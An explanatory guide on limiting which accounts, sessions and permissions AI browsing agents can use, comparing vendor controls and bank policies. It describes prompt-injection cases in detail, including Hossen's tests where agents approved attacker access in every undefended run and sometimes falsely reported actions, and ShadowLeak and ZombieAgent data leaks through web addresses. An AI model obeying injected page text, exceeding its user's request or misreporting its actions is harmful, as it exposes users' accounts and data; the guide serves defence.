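Users can work out which accounts their own agent can reach in the same way. They list the accounts open in its browser, then add any account that these could unlock without a further check. They repeat this for each account they add until the list stops growing.

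The result is a worst case, because a reset takes several steps, the agent may refuse one of them, and the user may notice an unexpected email. The accounts an agent could reach through password resets matter most for deliberate attacks, since an agent that misreads a page is unlikely to reset a chain of passwords. For ordinary mistakes, the accounts that are already open matter more.

An agent can complete some errands that involve email without access to the mailbox. If a shop emails a code during checkout, the user can open the message on a phone and type the code into the shop's page. The agent can then continue without seeing any other email.

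### Working signed out

Many errands require no account. In July 2026, OpenAI launched a browsing agent that runs on a remote computer, and at launch it worked only on public pages. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gave examples such as checking restaurant availability, finding an item in a nearby shop, comparing flights and requesting quotes through public forms. The agent could not sign in or pay, so it could not do errands that depended on past orders, saved cards or members' prices. For the ink errand, the user would have had to supply the cartridge's model number and buy the cartridge themselves.

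OpenAI's Atlas browser offered a "logged out mode", which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), limited the agent's access to sensitive data and the risk of its acting as the user on websites. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, considered signed-in use most suitable for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. For example, adding ingredients to a shopping basket was generally safer than reviewing the user's emails and taking whatever actions they called for.

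Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised logged out mode but thought it unfair that signed-in use left security decisions to users. Stuckey's advice about trusted sites is particularly hard to follow, since the instructions in Brave's test were in a comment on Reddit, a well-known site. A user might do better to ask whether strangers can post text where the agent will read it, and how narrow the requested action is.

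Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes the two browsers that users of the desktop app now choose between. The built-in browser keeps its own cookies and sign-ins, while an extension for Chrome can use the sessions the user already has there.

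OpenAI's remote browser now supports sign-in too. The user types the password into a secure form that the model cannot see, so the agent gets the session without the password. But OpenAI keeps that session for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Sessions can therefore accumulate, and each new task starts with all of them, including any it doesn't need.

Connectors can also undo the protection of browsing while signed out. In one launch example, the agent tracks a package using details from a connected email account and a public tracking page. The browser is signed out, but the agent can still read private messages.

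### Accounts, checkouts and cards for the agent

When a task needs an account, the user can sometimes create one for the agent. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) suggests that companies give agents their own credentials, which can have fewer permissions than those of the employee who started the agent. At home, a user might set up a second shop account with its own email address. An agent with only those two accounts could not reach any of the eight accounts in the example.

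The user's mailbox can be the recovery address for the agent's mailbox, but the agent's mailbox must not be the recovery address for any of the user's own accounts, because the agent could then reset those accounts' passwords.

A new account has no history, so the agent could not look up the cartridge the user bought last spring. The agent also could not change an existing booking, spend the user's loyalty points or handle anything tied to the user's legal identity, such as a tax return. Some sites allow only one account per person. Sharing features can restore some of this access. For instance, a calendar service may let the user share one calendar with the agent's account and keep the others private.

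With guest checkout, the agent doesn't need access to a shop account. It fills the basket and enters the delivery address, then the user checks the order and types in the card number. This doesn't work for shops that require an account, or for subscriptions, store credit and members' prices. Returns may also take more effort, because the purchase doesn't appear in an order history.

If the agent has to pay without the user present, a card with a spending cap limits the loss. Some card companies issue virtual cards, which are separate card numbers that can have their own limits. With a cap of 60 dollars, the agent could buy a 35-dollar cartridge but not 400 dollars' worth of gift cards. The user should first remove any other saved cards from the shop account, since the agent could use one of those instead.

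A capped card blocks purchases above its limit. It can also be declined at hotels and car hire firms, which often reserve a deposit on top of the price, and it may interrupt a subscription when the money runs out. It protects only the user's money, so an agent with access to the mailbox could still read private messages and reset the passwords of the other four accounts.

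## What should be checked in the browser before a task starts?

Before a task starts, the user should check which accounts are logged in on the agent's browser and log out of any the task doesn't need. The open tabs don't show all of them, because an account can stay logged in after its tab is closed. It is easier to give the agent its own new browser profile, which starts with no accounts logged in.

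### A review in five steps

Suppose the user wants the agent to reorder the ink cartridge in their everyday browser, where the shop, a mailbox, a photo album and a forum thread about printers are open. A review of tabs and sessions has five steps:

1. List the open tabs in every window and the accounts they belong to.
2. Ask whether the task would fail without each one.
3. Close the tabs that the task can do without, and sign out of those sites and any other sensitive ones.
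4. Run the task and check that the agent has stopped.
5. End the sessions opened for the task and revoke any permissions granted during it.

Listing the tabs matters because some agents can read them all. According to Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*, the agent in the Edge browser has access to every tab in the current window. The errand doesn't need the open email or the forum thread, but the email could end up in the agent's notes, and a comment in the thread could carry an injected instruction. With Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the user should switch to the shop's tab before opening the side panel. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, opening the panel takes a screenshot of the active tab, and the extension saves panel conversations to the user's history.

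The second step excludes accounts that are convenient but unnecessary. The mailbox might help the agent find last spring's receipt, but the shop's order history has the same information.

Signing out of an account stops the agent from opening it later by going to its address. To check that it worked, the user can open the site in a new tab and see whether a sign-in page appears. Traces of the account may remain in the browsing history, which can include search terms and the addresses of internal company pages. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that requests the user's permission each time before it reads this history. A user who only wants the agent to order ink has no reason to agree.

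Stopping an agent can take more than one click. Gemini Spark, a Google agent, can work through the user's Chrome browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that if the user stops the browsing, Spark may continue in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press Stop in Spark.

The last step is to remove this task's access so that it doesn't carry over to the next one. According to OpenAI, clearing a site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings signs the remote browser out of that site. Standing permissions need reviewing too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* shows where to find the sites that the user has told Claude it may always act on. Google's password manager lists the sites where Gemini may sign in. Any access the agent has given to an outside application needs revoking separately, in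 the settings of the account concerned.

### What closing a tab leaves behind

Closing a tab does not end a session, and quitting the browser may not either. Some cookies are meant to be deleted when the browser quits, but a browser that reopens the previous tabs when it starts may keep them.

Signing out is more effective, although single sign-on can undo it. Suppose the user signed in to the photo site with a Google account and has now signed out of the photo site but not Google. When the agent opens the photo site again, the site can redirect the browser to Google. Google recognises its own cookie and sends the browser back with proof of the user's identity, and the photo site starts a new session. If the user has approved the site before, this can take a second or two and require no password or click. To keep the agent out, the user has to sign out of Google too.

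Related sites can also share one cookie. When a user signs in at example.com, the site can set a cookie that the browser sends to mail.example.com and photos.example.com as well. Closing the photos tab doesn't end access to the account while that cookie remains, and clearing the data for photos.example.com alone may not remove it.

The browser may also store login details that the agent can use to sign in again. With the user's permission, Google's password manager can sign Gemini in to a site without showing Gemini the password. Copilot in Edge has no access to saved passwords, so signing out of an account blocks Copilot more reliably than it blocks Gemini.

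An everyday browser is hard to review completely. Its settings list the sites that have stored data, but they don't show which ones the user is still signed in to, and many entries come from advertisers. Users will probably check the accounts they remember and miss some of the rest.

Some tasks also start when nobody is there to check the browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes recurring tasks that run daily, weekly, monthly or yearly. A user who checked the browser when setting up a weekly task may have signed in to a dozen more sites by the tenth run.

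### Why a separate profile removes more risk

A browser profile is a set of cookies, saved passwords, payment cards, history and extensions that the browser keeps apart from other profiles. A new profile has none of these unless the user adds them.

Suppose the user with eight accounts from the earlier example has an everyday browser that is signed in to all eight and has saved the passwords. The airline, photo, streaming and social accounts need only a password to sign in, while the mailbox, bank and employer accounts also require a phone or security key.

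| Browser the agent works in | Accounts it could reach |
|---|---|
| Everyday profile, all tabs open | 8 |
| Everyday profile, only the shop's tab open | 8 |
| Everyday profile, signed in only to the shop, with saved passwords the agent can use | 5 |
| New profile, signed in only to the shop, with no saved passwords | 1 |

Closing tabs hides the pages' contents, but the agent can still reach all eight accounts. Signing out puts the three accounts with a second factor out of its reach. Only the new profile reduces the number it can reach to one, and the user stays signed in to every account in their everyday browser. Without a separate profile, they would have to sign back in to seven accounts after each task, and would probably soon stop signing out.

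A separate profile also makes a forgotten account less dangerous. If the agent reaches an account that the user hasn't signed in to there, it normally stops at the sign-in page, and the user can decide whether the task needs that account. In the everyday browser, the account could still be signed in without the user noticing.

Extensions are another reason to give the agent its own browser profile. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) describes ClaudeBleed, a flaw disclosed in May 2026 that let another Chrome extension give Claude commands, even one that had asked for no permissions. A new profile contains no other extensions unless the user installs them. An earlier flaw, ShadowPrompt, let any website send Claude instructions as though the user had typed them, without the user clicking anything. Reviewing tabs before a task offers little protection against a flaw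 like that, because the attack can come during ordinary browsing. Users can limit the damage by installing the agent's extension only in the agent's profile.

Borah's employer sells security for AI agents, but the companies that make the agents give similar advice. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without banking, health or government accounts. Microsoft suggests deleting all cookies before using Copilot or starting with a new profile. Brave automatically creates a separate profile when the user switches on its agent, and that profile shares no cookies or sign-ins with the everyday one.

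A new profile can fill up with saved logins and payment details. If the user turns on synchronisation, the browser may copy in the passwords and cards from the everyday profile. A new browser can have the same problem from the start. The set-up for OpenAI's Atlas, for example, invited users to import their saved passwords. If the user never signs out of anything in the agent's profile, after a year it may be signed in to nearly as many accounts as the everyday one.

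The profile also doesn't limit what the agent can reach within an account the task needs. Borah reports an attack demonstrated in August 2026 in which a request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail messages and share their Google Drive. The attack also took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. A profile signed in only to Google would still have exposed Drive, which uses the same sign-in, and password resets might have given access to some of the other accounts. A user could keep one profile for email and another for shopping, so that a product review the agent reads while shopping cannot lead it into the mailbox.

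### Which controls current products offer

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that Atlas is gone, so the table below covers the three browsers that ChatGPT can use instead. The other five products in the table still exist, but not everyone can use them. Microsoft is offering its agent first to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, Google is releasing auto browse gradually, and Brave's agent is experimental and has to be switched on by the user.

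Comet is still in development too. Perplexity released a new iPhone version in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Perplexity updates Comet browser with optimization for iPhone Duo*). But since September, letting the assistant control the browser has required credits for another product, Perplexity Computer, according to Cubbins's *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason* (2026).

Comet's most detailed controls are for companies. Morales, in *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, explains that an organisation's administrators can give the assistant full control of a domain, limit it to reading, or block it. Individual users have a simpler panel that lets them block the assistant on chosen sites or turn off its actions altogether, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025). The Hans India's *Perplexity’s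 Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* adds that the assistant asks before signing in or making a purchase. HUMAN Security's *Perplexity Comet* notes that the assistant can follow the open tabs and act with the signed-in user's privileges.

The table gives the default settings, mostly from the vendors' own documentation. A dash means that the documentation lists no such control.

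| Product | Tabs and sessions available | Blocked categories | Permission for each site | Pauses on sensitive sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, remote browser | Its own only; sign-ins last between tasks | – | Asks at each new site | Confirms payments, bookings and similar commitments |
| ChatGPT, built-in browser | Its own only | – | Asks at each new site | – |
| ChatGPT, Chrome extension | The user's tabs and sessions | – | Asks at each new site | – |
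| Claude in Chrome | Active tab and a group of tabs for Claude; the profile's sessions | Adult, pirated content | Asks when a safety check finds a risk | Asks before financial sites |
| Gemini in Chrome | Open tabs; every signed-in site | – | User approves a plan; Gemini chooses the sites | Aims to ask before sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| Edge | Tabs in the window; signed-in sites | Adult, gambling | Asks at unfamiliar sites | May ask the user to watch or take over at banks and email |
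| Comet | Open tabs; signed-in sites | – | User can block chosen sites | Asks before signing in or buying |
| Brave | A separate profile with no sessions from the everyday one | Unencrypted pages, sites flagged as unsafe | None | Asks when a second model judges that an action doesn't fit the request |

The column on tabs and sessions matters most for limiting damage. Brave and two of the ChatGPT options start without the user's sessions. In the other products, the agent can use any session already in the profile. If the agent has no session at a site, the site's server keeps it out of the user's account, even if the model follows an injected instruction.

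A pause is weaker because the software must first recognise that a site or action is sensitive. Borah calls Claude's restrictions soft boundaries and reports a test in which the agent visited a site outside the plan the user had approved, although Anthropic's guide says Claude will ask before departing from such a plan.

The blocked categories do little to protect valuable accounts, because none of these products blocks banks, mailboxes or health sites as a category. Borah wrote in September that Claude in Chrome blocked financial sites outright, but Anthropic now says Claude asks for permission first, so older descriptions of these controls can mislead. Anthropic's guide does forbid purchases in every mode, so for the ink errand, Claude could fill the basket, but the user would have to place the order.

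Disconnecting an app from an AI agent doesn't always keep the agent out of that account. Google notes that Gemini in Chrome can use websites even when the user hasn't connected the related apps to Gemini. If someone disconnects Gmail in Gemini's settings but stays signed in to Gmail in Chrome, Gemini can still reach the account through the browser.

Users who have to work in their everyday profile can block the agent from specific sites in Edge, Comet and ChatGPT. Blocking the mailbox, bank and password manager takes a few minutes and doesn't have to be repeated before every task.

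Edge also has a strict setting that requires the user's approval before the agent works on any site. Brave decided against prompts for each site because it believes frequent, uninformative warnings teach people to ignore them.

A user also has to trust that a setting works as labelled. Faisal (2026) reports in *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* that two Comet users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet kept sending the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off the relevant setting. Perplexity had not responded when Faisal wrote, and no court has ruled on the claim. The claim concerns data sent to Perplexity, not what an agent does in an account. Still, most users would have no way to notice such a fault, whereas they can check that they are signed out of a site.

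### Do people choose sensible limits?

Most of these controls depend on the user choosing well, and an early choice can carry over to later tasks. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* found that Atlas used whichever mode the user first ran the agent in, signed in or signed out, as the default for later tasks. Someone whose first task needed an account would then run the next one signed in by default, even if it only compared laptops. Zenity Labs expected such users to work signed in most of the time, but did not measure how many did.

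Atlas is no longer available, but current products also save users' choices. Claude's side panel starts in a mode that approves most actions automatically, and if the user changes the mode, the panel keeps the new one for later sessions. That helps a user who chose the stricter mode, but if a user turned off all approvals for one harmless task, they will still be off for the next task.

The best evidence on how well people set permissions comes from *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a study by Wu, Yang and colleagues for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They asked 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 questions, the assistant requested permission to share data with a tool, for example to book a trip. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing, either just this time or always. In five of the questions, the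 request included data that the task did not need.

No participant made the right choice for every piece of data, and only 18.7% were right at least 90% of the time. Participants shared too much much more often than too little. Nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, while 8.9% never withheld data the task needed.

People were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task required them, but shared a workspace name, an obscure detail from office software, in 88.9% of cases where it wasn't needed. This is worrying for account access because some of the accounts most useful to an attacker, such as a mailbox, don't look as risky as a bank account.

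Participants also tended to trust the assistant's requests. Before deciding on permissions, they picked out the data they thought each task needed. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they correctly believed it didn't. Knowing what a task needs helps, but many people will still share more when asked.

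Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy. It could save people from answering many prompts, but it predicts what they would allow, which is often more than the task requires.

The study tested choices about data in made-up scenarios, so its error rates do not carry over directly to browser sessions. Participants had nothing real to lose, which may have made them careless, but they were also asked about privacy first and shown a warning with every permission question. Most people get less encouragement to be careful before ordering ink. Choosing accounts may also be easier than judging dozens of separate pieces of data. It is harder in an everyday browser, where the user has to think of every account the agent should not reach, than in a new profile, where they only have to decide whether to give it access to the shop account.

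## Is it safer to let the agent only read and summarise?

A user who is unsure which accounts to open to an agent can instead let it read but not change anything. This is safer if software enforces the limit, because an agent that cannot submit a form cannot use one to place an unwanted order. But merely asking the agent for a summary leaves it with all its usual abilities, and even an agent that can only read may leak private data or pass on a false message from a page.

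### Three meanings of "read-only"

A read-only task is a request only to read or summarise, such as "summarise this page". The request doesn't change what the software allows the agent to do. The agent can still click, type and send, so the user relies on the model not to.

The software around the model can also limit the agent to reading, by accepting commands to open and read pages but not to click buttons or fill in forms. An injected instruction to approve something then has no effect. The agent can usually still open web addresses, though, and each time it does, it sends a request to somebody's server. Some links, such as certain unsubscribe links, also take effect as soon as anyone opens them.

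A service can also issue a connector token that allows only reading, so an agent with a read-only connection to a bank cannot move money through it. The limit covers only that connector. An agent that can only read a mailbox through its connector can still send an email if it also works in a browser signed in to that mailbox.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | What it prevents | What can still happen |
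|---|---|---|---|
| A request for a summary | The model | Unwanted actions, as long as the model follows the user | Anything the agent can normally do |
| An agent that cannot click or type | The software around the model | Orders, approvals and deletions made through forms | Leaks through web addresses and images, misleading summaries |
| A token limited to reading | The service that holds the data | Changes to that account through the connector | Leaks through other tools, actions in a signed-in browser, misleading summaries |

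### What agents did when asked only for a summary

In Hossen's billing scenario, the agent had a read-only task but gave an outside application access to the user's account. The attacker had added only a two-sentence note to the page, which presented approving this access as a step towards the summary. The note did not tell the agent to ignore its user.

Hossen ran the test in June 2026 with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agent approved the access in all 53 runs without a defence. The approval screen showed an access code containing the word "privileged" every time. In ten of the runs, the screen also displayed a request to review the details before approving, but the agent still approved the access.

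A second scenario gave the agent more freedom. The user asked it to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note supplied a webhook, a web address where the service would send the account's billing events. The agent registered it in all 20 undefended runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, no agent registered or approved anything, even though the guide still linked to the settings page. The harmless version of the summary page had no link to the approval screen, so that comparison was weaker.

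Hossen then told the model, in an added instruction, that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. With Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. Ten runs leave a wide margin, from about 35% to 93%, but the instruction clearly did not stop the attacks reliably. It worked much better on another version of the pages, where only 1 attack in 10 succeeded. On that version, the approval screen used standard terms such as "OAuth consent" and the page's code marked the note as untrusted, which real attackers have no reason to do. A user who adds "don't approve anything" to a request may get some protection but can't count on it.

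The 53 out of 53 result is not a general failure rate for browsing agents. Neither model is among the most recent, and Hossen used one direct, clearly visible note in each scenario. Some real services would also ask for the password again before the approval, but the test service never did.

Approval rates varied with the model and the wording. On the labelled pages, without the added instruction, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 for Haiku 4.5. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, Haiku 4.5 approved in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The open model gpt-oss-120b approved in all three runs with the direct note and in two of three with the less direct one. A current model with good safeguards might refuse nearly every time, but the user would still be relying on it to refuse, because an agent asked only for a summary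 can still press the button.

### A check that the page cannot influence

Hossen's defence adds a check to the service that carries out the action and leaves the model unchanged. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorises. For an approval, the list names the outside application and the account it may access. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. A request for a summary authorises nothing, so its list is empty.

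The service receives a list of permitted requests before the agent opens any page. When the agent presses the button, the service compares the request with that list and rejects anything that isn't on it. An attacker's note can change what the agent requests, but it can't change the list.

In each of 70 attack runs with this check (53 with the approval and 17 with the webhook), the agent sent the attacker's request and the service rejected it. Some agents tried again after the rejection, so the service rejected 103 requests in all. In 73 runs where the user had asked for the action, the agent completed it with the check in place.

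The list has to be specific. In one variation, the user authorised access to an archive account, but the request on the page was for the main one. Haiku 4.5 submitted the request for the main account in all five runs, and the service rejected it because the account did not match. A list that named only the application would have allowed the request. GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight runs and submitted nothing.

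Users can't add this check themselves. The service has to identify when an agent is using the session and receive the list in a way that no web page can interfere with. Hossen's test server received the list directly, and the program that derived lists from tasks recognised only the wordings in the experiment. A version for everyday requests would sometimes block actions that users wanted and allow others that they didn't.

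Users can already stay signed out of the billing service, which would also have stopped the approval if the agent had no way to sign in.

### How an agent that only reads can leak data

An agent that can only read may still leak private data by including it in the address of a web page or image it requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the agent may make this request in the background, to display an image or preview a link, and the user may never notice.

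Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak of this kind that the security company found in 2025 in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that reads many sources and writes a report on them. The user had connected Gmail and allowed the agent to browse the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden by its formatting, so that a person would see an ordinary message. When the user later asked for research on the day's emails, the agent read the attacker's message along with a genuine one from the personnel department. It took an employee's name and home address from the genuine email and sent them to the attacker's server by opening a web address that included them.

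In ShadowLeak, the agent never changed anything in the mailbox, so a token limited to reading would not have prevented the leak. The user saw no sign of it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, whereas a chat program that leaks data through an image sends the request from the user's own device, where an employer's security software might detect it.

Radware's early, plainer attempts on Deep Research failed, and its researchers reworked the email several times before the attack succeeded in every repeated test. Radware sells protection against such attacks, but OpenAI treated the flaw as real. A spokesperson confirmed to The Record (*OpenAI fixes zero click ShadowLeak vulnerability*) that the report had come through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

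Radware soon got around that fix. According to its *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so it could open addresses only as it had received them. But an agent given several ready-made addresses still reveals information by which one it opens, and Radware used this to get data out again. It reported the new attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

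In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule. ChatGPT automatically opens an address only if a separate program, which scans the public web without access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. An address made up to carry one user's data is unlikely to be in that record. If the address isn't there, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because many of them redirect visitors, so a link to one can lead to an attacker's site. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that ChatGPT may show the user the information it is about to send and ask for confirmation.

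This rule closes the most obvious route, but others probably remain. The security blog Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests also preventing the agent from opening the same address repeatedly, though a little data could still get out. According to the post, the protection works only if OpenAI's developers build it into every feature that fetches web content.

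Limiting an agent to read-only access to a mailbox does not fully protect the accounts that depend on that mailbox. Someone trying to break into the user's airline account, for example, can request a password reset and then needs only the code that arrives by email. A hijacked agent can supply that code, but the attacker must receive it before it expires, which makes this harder than stealing old messages.

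### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a setting, Lockdown Mode, that closes most of these routes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, so browsing sends no request outside OpenAI's network. An injected instruction to open the attacker's address can still reach the model, but the attacker's server receives no request.

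The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user. It stops ChatGPT from downloading files or retrieving images from the web. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June that, for personal accounts, the setting blocked live connectors and any changes made through them. The setting still allowed connectors that search a copy of the user's data that OpenAI already holds, since those searches send no live request to another company.

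Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it applies fixed rules instead of asking an AI model, which an attacker might also fool, to decide what is safe. He also concluded that if the mode is necessary, ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. He considers the route by which data leaves to be by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making an AI system much less useful. That may be true of a chat assistant working on a user's files, but a browsing agent needs live pages for most of its work.

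For the ink errand, Lockdown Mode rules out almost everything. ChatGPT could read an uploaded receipt and identify the cartridge, or summarise an old review of it, but it could not check today's price or place the order. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concluded that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, but that the trade-off is worthwhile for anyone handling sensitive data. OpenAI's original announcement recommended the mode more narrowly, for a small group such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users don't need it.

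OpenAI warns in *Lockdown Mode* that even with the mode on, data could still leak through apps the user has enabled, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques. Check Point soon found a flaw in another ChatGPT feature that let data out despite Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

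Lockdown Mode also has gaps by design. It does not restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can switch it off for a single chat, for example to run a live search, but it does not affect ChatGPT's memory, so if memory is on, the unprotected chat may contain details that ChatGPT saved from a protected one.

OpenAI's advice to workplace administrators is useful for judging any connector. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, because reading leaves nothing behind for an attacker to see. It still rates reading as a medium risk, since the agent may pick up private data that then leaks through another feature. Writing becomes a high risk when the administrator can't be sure who will see the result. By that reasoning, adding a note to a private document is safer than posting a comment on a public page.

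Alongside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features whose risks its safeguards do not yet fully address. For example, the setting that gives Codex internet access has a label and an explanation of what the change involves. The labels do not block anything, and OpenAI plans to remove each one once it considers the feature's risk low enough for general use.

### Misleading summaries

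Lockdown Mode does not stop injected text from reaching the model, so a page can still distort the answer. This can cause harm even if the agent takes no action, because a user who believes the summary can end up doing what the attacker wanted.

*ChatGPhish*, from the security company Permiso, showed in May 2026 how this could work with ordinary web pages. Researchers added instructions to the description of a software project on GitHub. When a user opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it, the answer gave an accurate summary followed by a fake security alert. The alert claimed that someone had added a new device to the user's account and offered a link to click. ChatGPT presented it in the same style as the rest of the answer, with nothing to show that it came from the page.

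In another version, the answer included a QR code. A user who scanned it with a phone would go to the attacker's site without the computer's browser checking the address. ChatGPT also fetched the QR code image automatically, which gave the attacker the user's IP address and the time the summary appeared. The same technique worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers had built.

OpenAI could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's first report. It classified a more detailed report as not applicable, then marked it as a duplicate of an earlier one. Permiso published its findings on 29 May without reporting a fix. The test shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work or how many users would fall for it.

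Hossen's experiment produced a similar result by accident. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked the agent from approving the access, the agent's summary still listed the approval as a next step for the reader. The agent never pointed out in its summaries that the instruction was unrelated to the task. A user who followed the advice would press the button themselves, and a check designed to stop agents might accept the click as a genuine decision. In two more runs, the agent wrongly reported that it had approved the access.

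False information can also last beyond one answer. In the ZombieAgent research, Radware used a shared file to change what ChatGPT remembered about a user, including their medical history, and this led to harmful advice in later conversations.

A user can handle most of these cases by treating any request in a summary as unverified. If the summary includes a security alert, the user should ignore any link in it and open the account in the usual way. If it recommends approving access, the user should find out who is asking and why. A slanted product description is harder to catch because nothing in it looks like a request. For an important decision, the user has to read the original.

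### Four reading tasks in order of risk

The risk of a reading task depends on how much private data the agent can see, who can add text that it will read, and how data could get out. The table ranks four common cases from least to most risky. In all four, the agent cannot change anything.

| What the agent reads | Private data it could leak | Who could plant instructions | Ways for data to get out |
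|---|---|---|---|
| A public page, while signed out | None from the user's accounts | The page's owner, commenters, advertisers | Web addresses and images, but with little to carry |
| One private document, without live browsing | That document | Anyone who wrote or edited it | Few, if the program fetches no outside images |
| A whole mailbox, without live browsing | Years of messages and any new sign-in codes | Anyone who can send an email | Few, if the program fetches no outside images |
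| A whole mailbox, with live browsing | The same messages and codes | Anyone who can send an email, and the owners of pages the agent visits | Any web address the agent can open |

For a public page, the main concern is a misleading summary. The conversation itself can contain private details, so it makes sense to start a new chat and leave out anything the task doesn't need.

A private document gives an attacker more to steal, but the user can see how much it could expose. A tenancy agreement that the user uploads might reveal their address and rent, but nothing about their other correspondence. A document that the user wrote alone is much safer than one written by a stranger, which could contain hidden instructions.

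A mailbox is worse because it holds far more and anyone can add to it. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* described another flaw, in which what an attacker could take depended on what the user's ChatGPT session could already access. Check Point's researchers demonstrated it by taking data from a connected Gmail account. They could not have used the flaw to get the emails if the account had not been connected.

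An agent that can read a mailbox and browse the live web has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, even if it can't send email. The ShadowLeak attack needed only mailbox access and browsing. OpenAI's checks on web addresses have since made such leaks harder, but the user still depends on those checks working in every feature.

A task's place in this order depends on what the agent can access and do, not on how the request is worded. Brave's attack on Comet began with a request that sounds like the safest case, summarising a public post, but the browser was signed in to Gmail and the agent could also click and post. The risk was therefore higher than in any row of the table.

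Users can often reduce the risk by giving the agent less to read. Someone who wants a long email thread summarised can save the thread as a file and upload it to a chat with no connected accounts or live browsing. A hostile message in the thread can still distort the summary, but the agent has no access to the rest of the mailbox.

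## How much access to a bank account is reasonable?

For most people, a reasonable limit is read-only access to the accounts they want the agent to look at. If the agent has to pay for things, it should pay from a separate account that holds only what the user could afford to lose. An agent that has the bank password, or works in a browser signed in to the bank, can often move all of the user's money, and the user may have no right to a refund.

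### What the banks reported

On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that major US banks had detected outside AI agents in customers' accounts (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). Customers had generally given the agents permission and a password, which breaks most banks' rule that customers must sign in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

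The evidence that agents went beyond their instructions is thin. It comes from unnamed people, and Mills doesn't say how many accounts were involved or cite a case in which a customer lost money. Many banks also cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so they can hardly be sure that an agent exceeded its instructions, and they could also miss cases where one did.

American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explains that an agent using the customer's phone, internet address and login looks like the customer to the bank. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

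### How each bank responded

Several banks had announced limits the week before. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, sets out three of them:

- JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts, citing "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. It is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until they are ready.
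- Citi does not let outside agents sign in to customer accounts or make transactions there. Customers can still give certain data-sharing companies read-only access.
- Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wants a person to approve any money leaving an account.

Morgan Stanley has also begun blocking outside agents, according to Mills's sources. Its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both can be true, because an agent authorized by a customer is not necessarily rogue, and a bank can block agents before they cause trouble. Mills also names Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, but doesn't describe any specific measure it has taken.

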